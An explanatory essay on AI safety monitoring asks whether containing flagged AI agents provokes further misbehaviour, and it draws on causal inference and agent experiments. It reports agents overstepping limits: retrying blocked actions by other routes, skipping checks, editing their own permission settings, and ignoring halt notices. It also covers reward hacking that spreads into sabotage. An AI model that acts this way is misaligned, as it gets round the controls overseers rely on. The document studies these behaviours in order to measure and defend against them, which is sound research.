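# Randomly withholding safety interventions from flagged AI agents to test whether containment causes the misbehaviour it detects

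## Why monitoring records cannot show whether containment causes misbehaviour

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands, such as editing files, running programs or sending requests over a network, and reads the result of each command before choosing the next. Companies that deploy agents often attach a monitor, a second program that inspects what the agent does and flags actions or whole episodes (continuous runs on a task) that look like misbehaviour. After a flag, the operator's software usually blocks the action, restricts what the agent can reach, pauses the run or watches the agent more closely. These responses are called containment.

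Containment is meant to prevent harm, but it also changes the situation in which the agent takes its next step, so it could cause some of the misbehaviour that the monitor later records. Even complete logs cannot show an operator how often this happens. Researchers in medicine and economics faced the same problem well before anyone monitored an AI agent.

### Blocks and retries in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its original mode requires users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip the check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do real damage go through a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards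 blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the full process missed a larger share of dangerous actions than the quick filter alone, letting through 17% of the 52 that Anthropic had collected from real use.

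Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An October 22 update announced the same default for most other Claude apps.

The agent receives a denial as the result of its command, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block, and then continues the session. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and a person decides. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the total. When there was no person to ask, Anthropic's original design ended the session at the limit; under the current rules, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. The number of flags in a log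 therefore depends partly on how long the rules let an agent continue after its first flag.

Other developers use a similar arrangement. In the approval system of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to choose a safer alternative, and can then revise its plan. An allowed command returns its output as if no check had taken place. A block therefore stops the action and also gives the agent new text about a boundary it may not have known was there.

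In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose the agent then tries another route to the same deletion, and the classifier flags that as well. The log now holds two flags in sequence, with two possible explanations. The agent may already have been inclined to overstep, and would have continued even if the first command had not been blocked. Or the denial may have prompted the second attempt, because the agent treated it as another obstacle to finishing the task. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a deployment command failed a routine check and the agent retried it with an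 option that skips the check, which makes the second explanation at least credible.

It is also possible that neither command was misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians make the ambiguity precise with potential outcomes. For each flagged episode, let Y(1) be the outcome if the operator contains the episode and Y(0) the outcome if the operator does not, where each equals 1 if somebody detects misbehaviour after the flagged action and 0 otherwise. The effect of containment on that episode is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so if the operator blocks the action, the log contains Y(1) and Y(0) stays permanently unknown.

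Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 episodes, the software blocks every one, and the monitor then flags something else in 300 of them. If the agent would have misbehaved again in 300 episodes without the block, containment had no net effect. If it would have done so in only 100, containment added 200 cases, and if in 500, containment prevented 200. The log would be the same in all three cases, so it cannot show which one occurred.

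It is tempting to fill the gap with the episodes that the monitor never flagged. Let C = 1 mark the contained episodes and C = 0 the rest. The difference in average outcomes between them splits into two parts:

E[Y | C = 1] − E[Y | C = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | C = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | C = 1] − E[Y(0) | C = 0] )

The term directly after the equals sign is the average effect of containment on the episodes that received it. The term in brackets is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the groups even without containment. Monitors are designed to make that difference large. Suppose 5% of unflagged episodes go wrong, compared with 30% of contained ones. If the contained episodes would have gone wrong 30% of the time anyway, the whole 25-point difference is selection bias. If they would have gone wrong 10% of the time, selection bias accounts for 5 points and containment caused the other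 20.

Counting blocks within runs has the same weakness. A hard task can produce both more blocked commands and more failures, without either causing the other. The situation is different when a researcher sets the restrictions. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran twelve coding agents on the same 89 tasks under three levels of security policy, and under the strictest level every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Every agent met every task at every level, so differences in the tasks cannot explain the fall. (The study measured success and cost, not misbehaviour, and ran each task only three times per level.)

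### Overlap, and how a fixed threshold removes it

A comparison of contained and uncontained episodes could be fair if both groups included the same kinds of episode. This requires overlap, which means that every kind of flagged episode has some chance of being contained and some chance of not being contained. In symbols, 0 < P(C = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x, where C = 1 means the episode was contained and X is the episode's features.

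Most monitoring systems break this condition by design. For example, a monitor might score actions from 0 to 100, with software that blocks every action scoring 80 or above. An action that scores 85 then has probability 1 of containment, and an action that scores 60 has probability 0. The log will never include an action that scored 85 and was allowed to proceed, however many actions it records.

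The dangerous actions that auto mode lets through are a poor comparison group for the ones it blocks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had written as consent, for example reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared history. The missed actions therefore tend to come from sessions where the user had written something close to approval. Users can also manually approve and retry actions from a list of recent denials, but they presumably choose the ones they think are harmless.

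Machine-learning researchers study a general form of this problem as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term performativity for the causal influence of predictions on the thing they predict. It traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it described. A prediction can help prevent the predicted outcome or help cause it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A model that predicts a patient's return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Operators intend containment to prevent misbehaviour, but whether it sometimes causes misbehaviour is an empirical question.

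In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when existing data can reveal E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for a case with features x if somebody sets its prediction to ŷ. They proved that the data cannot in general determine this quantity if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. In a simplified version of their example, the outcome is y = αx + βŷ, where β is the effect of the prediction, and the deployed model computes ŷ = 2x. Then y = (α + 2β)x, so the data reveal only the sum α + 2β. If that sum is 3, the values α = 3 and β = 0 fit perfectly, and so do α = 1 and β = 1. More data from the same model cannot distinguish a prediction that has no effect from one that has a large effect.

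They also found three conditions under which the effect can be recovered, provided that somebody recorded the predictions:

- Randomness in the predictions. Cases with identical features then receive different predictions, which restores overlap. This asks for no assumption about the shape of the relationship, though it supports conclusions only about predictions that had some chance of occurring. In their simulations, which used 200,000 data points, a small amount of noise was enough.
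- A predictive model more complex than the direct link between features and outcome. If the model computes ŷ = 2x + x² and the direct link is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must have come through the prediction. The analyst has to know that the direct link is that simple, and that the two influences add together.
- Predictions that come in steps, such as block or allow, while everything else varies smoothly. A jump in outcomes at the step then measures the effect. To carry the answer beyond cases near the step, the analyst must again assume that the influences add.

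The additivity assumption is hard to defend for a monitor because it implies that a block changes later behaviour by the same amount in every kind of episode. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a goal of the agent's own. It reports that it does not currently see the last of these in practice. An agent that has mistaken a shared database for a test copy may well stop once it reads why it was blocked, but there is little reason to expect the same of an agent following an attacker's instructions.

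The remaining option is randomness. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when a prediction affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no decision, randomising the decision is enough to identify the prediction's effect, so the prediction itself need not be random. Random withholding applies this idea by keeping the monitor's verdicts unchanged and letting chance determine whether containment follows. The researchers' analysis assumes that one case's prediction does not affect other cases' outcomes. They also note that decision-makers avoid randomising because, for example, a lender would have to set interest rates at random.

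### Accuracy that containment itself produces

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) showed that harmful containment can raise the monitor's accuracy, so an operator cannot rely on a decline in accuracy to reveal the harm.

Their motivating case is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients, keeping it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. After deployment, the model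 therefore separates short from long survivors as well as it did before, or better.

The measure of separation here is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. The paper shows when a rise in the AUC after deployment indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. A newly installed monitor most closely resembles the case where the outcome is undesirable, nobody received the treatment before, and the new policy treats high-risk cases. In that case, the AUC rises if the treatment harms and falls if it helps.

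In an invented example, a monitor with no response attached flags 100 of 1,000 episodes. Misbehaviour follows in 30 of the flagged episodes and 45 of the other 900, which gives an AUC of about 0.66. The operator then switches containment on. Suppose containment provokes agents, so that misbehaviour follows in 50 of the flagged episodes and still in 45 of the rest. The AUC rises to about 0.74, and the share of flagged episodes followed by misbehaviour rises from 30% to 50%, so the monitor appears to have improved. If containment had instead worked and cut the 30 to 10, the monitor would have appeared to get worse, and someone might have proposed switching the monitor off.

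van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration, the property that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. If a model is calibrated before deployment and remains so afterwards, then acting on it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. A monitor whose scores stay true once containment begins is therefore no evidence that containment works.

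These results come from a deliberately simple model, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In medicine, a policy of treating the high-risk cases is also harmful only if the treatment hurts at least some patients. Most medical treatments come into use only after a trial has shown an average benefit, but a company can deploy a denial message without such a trial.

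Comparing the periods before and after containment began can also mislead. The same authors warn that other policies and general trends change in the meantime, and coding agents change quickly. Anthropic's documentation lists new categories of blocked action in successive software versions, so a rise in denials between two months may only reflect a longer list of rules. For hospitals, the authors prefer a trial that randomly chooses which care-givers have access to the model.

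### Comparing flagged sessions in two modes

An Anthropic comparison seems to come close to addressing this question. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model regraded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, from a reversible action in the user's own workspace (0), through damage such as deleting rows from a production database (7), to irreversible harm to a whole company (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

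The gap is large enough to take seriously as a description of those sessions, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because auto mode was not yet the default and users largely chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more work on production databases, where an accident of severity 7 is possible. The bias could also run the other way if users give their longest and most ambitious jobs to auto mode.

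Medical records can mislead in the same way. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of heart disease fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one example patient, the model gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. This does not mean she should stop taking the drug, because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and is not included in the model.

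Comparing only flagged sessions adds another problem, because the mode may affect which sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode produces 63 sessions with serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, the rate is 6.3%. If blocked attempts in auto mode also trigger flags, the pipeline might flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, most of them harmless because the block worked, and the rate is 2.4%. These are exactly the published percentages, even though both modes produced the same amount of serious harm. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each group nor the pipeline's criteria for flagging them, so the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

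Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their mode. Partway through a session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence about which reviewer catches more, but it doesn't show how containment affects an agent, because the agent never proposed the dangerous command and so had no denial to react to. The comparison of flagged sessions does involve real agents and real denials, but it compares two forms of containment, refusal by a person and refusal by a classifier. Even if Anthropic had assigned the modes at random, the result would not show how those agents would have behaved if nobody had stopped them.

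## How containment could increase detected misbehaviour

Containment could increase the misbehaviour an operator detects in at least five ways. A blocked agent may try another way to get the same result. A block may lengthen the episode, giving the agent more chances to misbehave. A restriction may create rules that only a restricted agent can break. Reviewers may look more closely at agents they have already contained. Finally, records of contained episodes may enter the training data of later models. Containment could just as well reduce misbehaviour, because a block can also stop or deter an agent.

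Laboratory experiments bear on most of these possibilities, but researchers who switch enforcement on and off have usually wanted to know whether it prevents harm. Blocking a deletion reduces harm whether the agent then gives up or tries ten more times. To find out whether a block provokes misbehaviour, researchers have to count what agents attempt afterwards and compare that with the count for agents that were not blocked. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) shows how little a count of harmful outcomes can reveal. The agent software it studies comes with a security test that uses six hostile web pages. None of the pages led to a harmful action in three runs, but the models never attempted one, so the safeguard had nothing to block.

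### A blocked agent tries another way

If containment increases detected misbehaviour in this way, contained episodes will show more attempts at the original goal than episodes where the intervention was withheld, and the extra attempts will come soon after the block. They would not necessarily mean that the agent had become more inclined to misbehave. Blocking the first attempt leaves the task unfinished, which gives the agent a reason to try again that it would not have if the attempt had succeeded.

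Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, provide the most detailed counts. They built a guard that checks each proposed action against a formal policy and blocks those that break it. They tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Each model did the tasks with no guard, with a guard that returned only a notice that the action had not run, and with a guard that also returned the broken rule and a hint.

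With the bare denial, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, so 363 of the calls were repeats. With the rule and the hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions, so 193 were repeats. About 5% of the blocked calls were technical faults, not policy denials. The wording of a denial seems to affect how often an agent tries again, but each task ran only once per condition, and the runs could diverge before any denial occurred.

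These counts of later attempts cover only the two guarded conditions. For the unguarded one, Sankar and colleagues replayed the records and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. The difference between 33 and 983 doesn't show how many forbidden calls the guard caused. Many of the blocked calls would probably have failed anyway, such as telecom agents' attempts to use tools that belonged to the customer's device. Also, an unguarded agent whose forbidden call succeeds doesn't need to repeat it.

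A language model also judged whether any action that ran had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes with no guard, 5.6% with the bare denial and 6.5% with the hint. This measures harm prevented, because actions the guard stopped never ran and so could not count. The judge was one of the five models under test, and the small difference between the two guarded conditions could easily be chance.

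Hossain and Mahmud gave an agent a tool for editing its own configuration. In some runs, they added a check that refuses changes to six settings that limit the agent, such as which directories it may write to and who may send it messages. They recorded attempts to change these settings separately from successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna attempted a change in 25 of 72 runs without the check and 26 of 72 with it. It succeeded in all 25 runs without the check and in none with it.

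The near-identical figures are based on whether a run included any attempt, not on how many it included. An agent makes its first attempt before it has been refused, so a refusal cannot affect whether a run counts. The experiment shows that the agent was equally inclined to overstep in both conditions, but not whether refusals provoke further attempts.

A follow-up test addresses that question more directly. After the agent's first reply, a simulated user rejected any refusal and told the agent to get the same result with the settings it could change. The agent attempted a protected change in 8 of the 18 runs with the floor. It also fell back on permitted substitutes, for example by switching on a network service for the local machine only and explaining the limit to the user. Because the user had asked for a workaround, these runs don't measure how often an agent looks for one unprompted.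 A more persistent model may behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks often kept trying after a block where earlier models had given up.

A second flag can also arise without any bad intention. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates casualty evacuation with a scripted planner instead of a language model. The script sends a casualty's record to the fastest facility and contains no rules about who may receive it. After a refusal, it tries the next facility or requests the missing authorisation.

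Without enforcement, the planner broke the rules in 77.0% of 400 episodes. With enforcement it never did, but 308 episodes, also 77.0%, contained at least one refusal. In 248 of these, enforcement first refused an action because of both its destination and a missing authorisation, then refused the retry because of the missing authorisation alone. Enforcement left the share of episodes with a detected problem unchanged but raised the number of detected problems per episode. The planner was scripted to retry, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often a language model would behave this way.

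Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small test with a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, using 12 episodes per condition. When an attacker had planted an instruction, the model reached the prohibited state in 6 of 12 episodes without enforcement and in none with it. With no attacker, the model reached that state in only 1 of 12 episodes without enforcement, yet when enforcement was on, the software refused an average of 4.6 actions per episode. An operator who counted refusals as misbehaviour would record a lot of it in episodes where little would have gone wrong. The main outcome is again harm prevented, because refusals can occur only when enforcement is on.

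### A block lengthens the episode

An agent that has to replan takes more actions, and each action is another chance to make a mistake. If this is the main reason containment increases detected misbehaviour, contained episodes will have more flags in total but not more per action, and some of the extra flags will be unrelated to the blocked goal.

The size of the effect depends on how many actions the block adds. Suppose each action has an independent probability q of being flagged. The probability of at least one flag in the next n actions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 2%, this is 33% for 20 actions, 36% for 22 and 45% for 30. A block that adds two actions to the original 20 therefore makes little difference, but one that adds ten or more could make a flag considerably more likely.

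In the evacuation simulation, enforcement added a median of two actions and one round of planning. Kekatos and colleagues compared the same scripted planner with and without enforcement, so the difference measures how much later activity a block adds. But the extra actions were mostly the planner's attempts to comply, and the figure would depend on the task and on how the agent replans.

Containment can also shorten an episode, most obviously by ending the run. Wang (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, using agents that write a plan and then review it for danger. An attacker inserted a harmful step into the plan and reinserted it each time the agent revised the plan. The only difference between the two conditions was whether the software recorded the reviewer's flag and let the run continue, or ended the run at any flag. Ending the run reduced the attack's success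 rate from 48.3% to 10.8% across a pooled set of models. In a separate set of runs on five commercial models, the rate fell to between 0% and 2%.

This is strong evidence that acting on a flag prevents harm, but it contains no information about later attempts. Wang counted every stopped run as a failed attack, whatever the plan contained, and a stopped run cannot include further attempts or last longer. Any misbehaviour that containment provokes is therefore more likely to appear under milder forms that leave the agent working.

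### A restriction creates new rules to break

A restriction turns some ordinary actions into violations. An agent could behave exactly as before and still be flagged more often, because some rules apply only to contained agents. In that case, the extra flags will all be for breaking those rules, and the difference between the groups will disappear if reviewers count only actions that would be misbehaviour in both groups.

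An experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) closely illustrates this, though it had another purpose. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried out a harmless check of a server's disk space, memory and running processes. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to halt and issue no further commands, but no software enforced it. The notice appeared in the output of the agent's own command in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

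None of the 40 agents stopped. They issued about 2.5 more commands each, roughly the rest of the check, and all 20 agents in a control group without the notice also finished the task. The agents apparently did what they would have done anyway, but about a hundred routine commands now counted as violations because of the notice. Munirathinam did measure later actions, and violations rose from zero with no sign that the agents had become more inclined to misbehave.

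The customer-service experiment contains a smaller example. Of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy. The original policy would have allowed those calls.

A restriction can also give an agent a reason to commit a new kind of offence. Hossain and Mahmud began their study after a user asked an agent to create a file in the user's home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and then wrote the file. Without the restriction, it would have written the file directly. But the incident did not recur in 24 later runs of the same request with GPT-5.6 Luna, so it may be rare, at least for that model.

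### Contained agents are watched more closely

After a flag, an operator may assign a human reviewer, switch on more detailed logging or apply a stricter monitor, any of which can reveal misbehaviour that would otherwise be missed. Suppose agents misbehave in 20 of 100 contained episodes and in 20 of 100 episodes where containment was withheld, but reviewers find 18 cases in the first group and only 10 in the second. Containment will appear to have caused eight more cases, even though the agents behaved the same way in both groups. This detection effect would disappear if both groups were examined equally closely, which the experiment has to be designed to do.

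Closer scrutiny can find more misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that a new monitoring system caught considerably more misaligned actions when it replayed earlier situations. That comparison was not between contained and uncontained agents, though, and there is little direct evidence that containment increases detection in this way. The customer-service experiment happens to show how recording can differ between the two conditions. The guard logged every call it stopped, while the unguarded figure of 33 is a minimum because it covers only calls with a lasting effect.

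The bias could also lower the contained group's figures. A user will notice if an uncontained agent deletes a database, but may not notice the same agent's smaller oversteps if a block prevents the deletion. Closer watching therefore won't necessarily inflate the contained group's figures, particularly if the operator relies on complaints.

### Records of containment enter training

The text used to train language models can include discussions of AI systems misbehaving. If records of contained episodes or general descriptions of AI as untrustworthy enter that text, a later model may learn that AIs behave this way. Misbehaviour would then increase in the next generation of models, whether or not their episodes were contained. A trial that randomly withholds containment from one model's episodes could not detect this effect, because it would not produce a difference between that model's contained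 and uncontained episodes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained a baseline model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most text about AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other. They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one.

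| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but documents about misbehaviour had a weaker effect than documents about good behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on scenarios the documents covered, and not at all on others. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra misalignment documents chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline, although some versions that received the documents late in training kept a lasting increase. The models answered single questions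 and performed no tasks, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

A containment record could resemble either the helpful or the harmful documents. Many of the helpful ones described an AI that considered a misaligned action and then chose the aligned one. A record in which an agent is blocked and finds a legitimate alternative is much like these, whereas a record in which the agent works around the block is more like the harmful documents. The effect on later models might therefore depend on which records a developer keeps.

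These effects may also fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The experiment was small and concerned a different value, but it suggests that a modest number of containment records would not necessarily have a lasting effect.

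Whether training presents an act as forbidden may also affect how widely a model misbehaves. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by cheating instead of doing the task. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as permitted, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently, learning to cheat when it was against the rules also taught the model to be a rule-breaker more generally.

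This could extend to containment. If developers train a model on tasks that include denials, and reward it for finishing a task even when it evades a denial, it may learn a broader habit of evasion. That remains a conjecture, since these experiments all test the effects of training rather than the effects of containment on an agent during use.

### Containment may stop or deter misbehaviour

An agent whose action is denied may learn of a limit it did not know about, lose access it needs for its next step, or hand the decision back to the user. Letting the flagged action proceed can also lead to further misbehaviour, because a successful first step may supply the password or permission for a second. If these effects outweigh the ones that increase misbehaviour, contained episodes will show fewer later attempts than episodes where containment was withheld. The reduction should be largest among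 agents that made an honest mistake.

Some of the best evidence comes from another of Munirathinam's experiments, because it changed only what the agent read. Agents received working login details for a server and a harmless request to check its disk space. In some runs, the server displayed a notice that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect. The control runs omitted the notice. The server let the agent in either way, so any withdrawal was the agent's own response.

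In the larger of two versions, with 20 runs per model, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly failed to connect to the server. Without the notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs. The agents also responded to what the notice meant. When it only gave a warning or asked them to slow down, none withdrew in the 176 runs where they had seen it. In the smaller version, however, GPT-4o went from withdrawing in all five runs to proceeding in four out of five when its instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check.

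This measures whether agents stop, which is closer to the question than harm prevented. It still differs from containment after a flag, because the agents had not yet done anything wrong or put any effort into the task. The order to halt mid-task is a closer match, and its results varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of its 20 runs in the same set-up. All ten of Gemini's control runs continued to the end.

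*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that agents divided equally sharply when a search tool refused a request. The questions had no answer in the material being searched. With an ordinary tool, which always returned some passages, agents often invented an answer. When the tool refused instead, three of the six agents (two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The other three barely changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%, though an instruction in the prompt raised their rate to 17.3%. Inventing an answer is a milder fault than evading a security control, but the experiment does compare what agents do with and without a refusal.

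Stating a rule in advance can also deter attempts. In a further condition of the configuration study, Hossain and Mahmud removed the floor and listed the six protected settings in the agent's instructions as forbidden. When users asked for a change by the setting's name, attempts fell from 17 of 36 runs to none. When users described only the result they wanted, the rule made no difference, with attempts in 10 of 36 runs compared with 8 of 36. A rule that described forbidden effects instead of naming settings had the reverse pattern. Each rule deterred attempts only when the request matched its wording. A denial might have the same weakness, because an agent could learn that one command is off limits without seeing that a different command with the same effect is too.

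Some second attempts are what an operator wants. In the customer-service experiment, some blocked agents met the missing requirement, for example by obtaining the customer's confirmation, and then made the same call properly. They did so for 34 denied actions (5.5%) after a bare denial and 48 (9.1%) after a denial with a hint. A monitor that treated every repeated request as defiance would count these as misbehaviour. The evacuation planner did better, reaching a compliant delivery in 80.5% of the episodes with a refusal, but its script told it how to respond.

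In Wang's experiments, when nobody intervened, none of 217 compromised runs returned to a clean plan through repeated self-review. The attacker kept reinserting the harmful step, so recovery was unlikely by design, but the result is a reasonable warning about persistent attacks. Munirathinam measured the benefit of intervening more directly, using software that ended a run as soon as a halt notice appeared. Agents left to obey the notice voluntarily took 195 further actions across 120 runs, while agents under the software took none.

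The sharp differences between models suggest that containment doesn't affect every agent the same way. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 episodes, of which 800 involve honest mistakes and 200 involve an agent determined to finish its task. Without containment, misbehaviour recurs in 20% of the honest-mistake episodes and 30% of the determined-agent episodes, or 220 in total. With containment, those rates change to 5% and 80%, or 200 episodes in total. The overall rate falls from 22% to 20%, even though containment has provoked 100 additional cases among the determined agents.

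## Stating the effect and measuring both groups alike

The claim that containment causes misbehaviour could refer to any of three effects, and each needs a different experiment:

- An effect on later actions in the same episode. The agent reads a denial and takes a different next step because of it. An operator can measure this by randomising individual flagged episodes and recording what each agent does afterwards.
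- An effect on later episodes of the same agent. Many agents begin each episode with no memory of earlier ones, so containment can carry over only through something that persists, such as a notes file that the agent reads at the start. To measure this, the operator has to keep a whole agent or user account in one group for many episodes.
- An effect on later models trained on the records. A developer would have to train one model with the containment records and another without them, then compare the two.

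One effect can occur without the others. An agent might obey a denial for the rest of an episode but write in its notes that the filter doesn't check scripts, then use a script in the next episode. Randomly withholding interventions one episode at a time measures only their effect on later actions in the same episode.

The operator has to leave the first flag out of the outcome, because it comes before containment and containment cannot have caused it. Every episode in the trial has a first flag, so the share of episodes with any flagged action is 100% in both groups. Counting all flags understates the relative effect. If contained episodes average 1.3 flags and withheld episodes average 1.1, the contained average is only 18% higher, but without the first flag the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, a threefold difference.

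The count should begin at the same point in both groups, immediately after the flagged action. Some agents issue several commands at once, and any commands issued in the same batch as the flagged one came before the denial, so they don't count either. The flagged action runs only in the withheld group, so any damage it does belongs in a separate tally of harm.

### Behaviour and detection

Even with the right starting point, the operator observes only detected misbehaviour. If there are no false alarms, then in each group:

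detected rate = true rate × probability of detection

The true rate is the share of episodes in which the agent misbehaves after the flag. The probability of detection is the share of those misbehaving episodes that the monitor or a reviewer records. The behavioural effect is any change that containment causes in the true rate. Containment can also change the probability of detection, which produces the detection effect.

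Suppose a trial has 1,000 contained episodes and 1,000 withheld ones, and agents misbehave in 10% of each group. Reviewers watch the contained agents closely and find 90% of the cases, but they find only 60% in the withheld group. The recorded misbehaviour rates are then 9% for contained episodes and 6% for withheld ones, so containment appears to increase misbehaviour by half, although the difference comes entirely from detection.

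Unequal detection can also hide a benefit. If containment had cut the true rate from 10% to 7%, the records would show 6.3% for the contained group (7% × 90%) and still 6% for the withheld group. An operator would see a slight increase even though containment had prevented three in ten cases.

With T for the true rate, D for the probability of detection, and subscripts 1 for contained and 0 for withheld, the difference in detected rates splits into two parts:

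T₁D₁ − T₀D₀ = D₀(T₁ − T₀) + T₁(D₁ − D₀)

The part containing T₁ − T₀ comes from behaviour and the part containing D₁ − D₀ comes from detection. When agents misbehave equally often in both groups, the behavioural part is zero and the detection part is 10% × 30 points, or 3 percentage points.

Graders also make false accusations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the fuller formula, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. If f is the probability that a grader records misbehaviour in an innocent episode, then:

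detected rate = T × D + (1 − T) × f

Solving for the true rate gives T = (detected rate − f) / (D − f). With f at 2% in both groups, the detected rates in the example would be 10.8% and 7.8%, and the formula corrects both to 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI graders, estimating D and f from a human-labelled sample.

### What a flag does to reviewers

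Wikipedia provides unusually clean evidence that a flag alone can change what gets detected. A tool called RCFilters puts a coloured mark beside recent edits when a machine-learning model's score for likely damage passes a threshold. Edits scoring just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, except that only those above it are marked. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) compared such edits on 23 language editions, using scores within 0.03 of each threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

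| Mark | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
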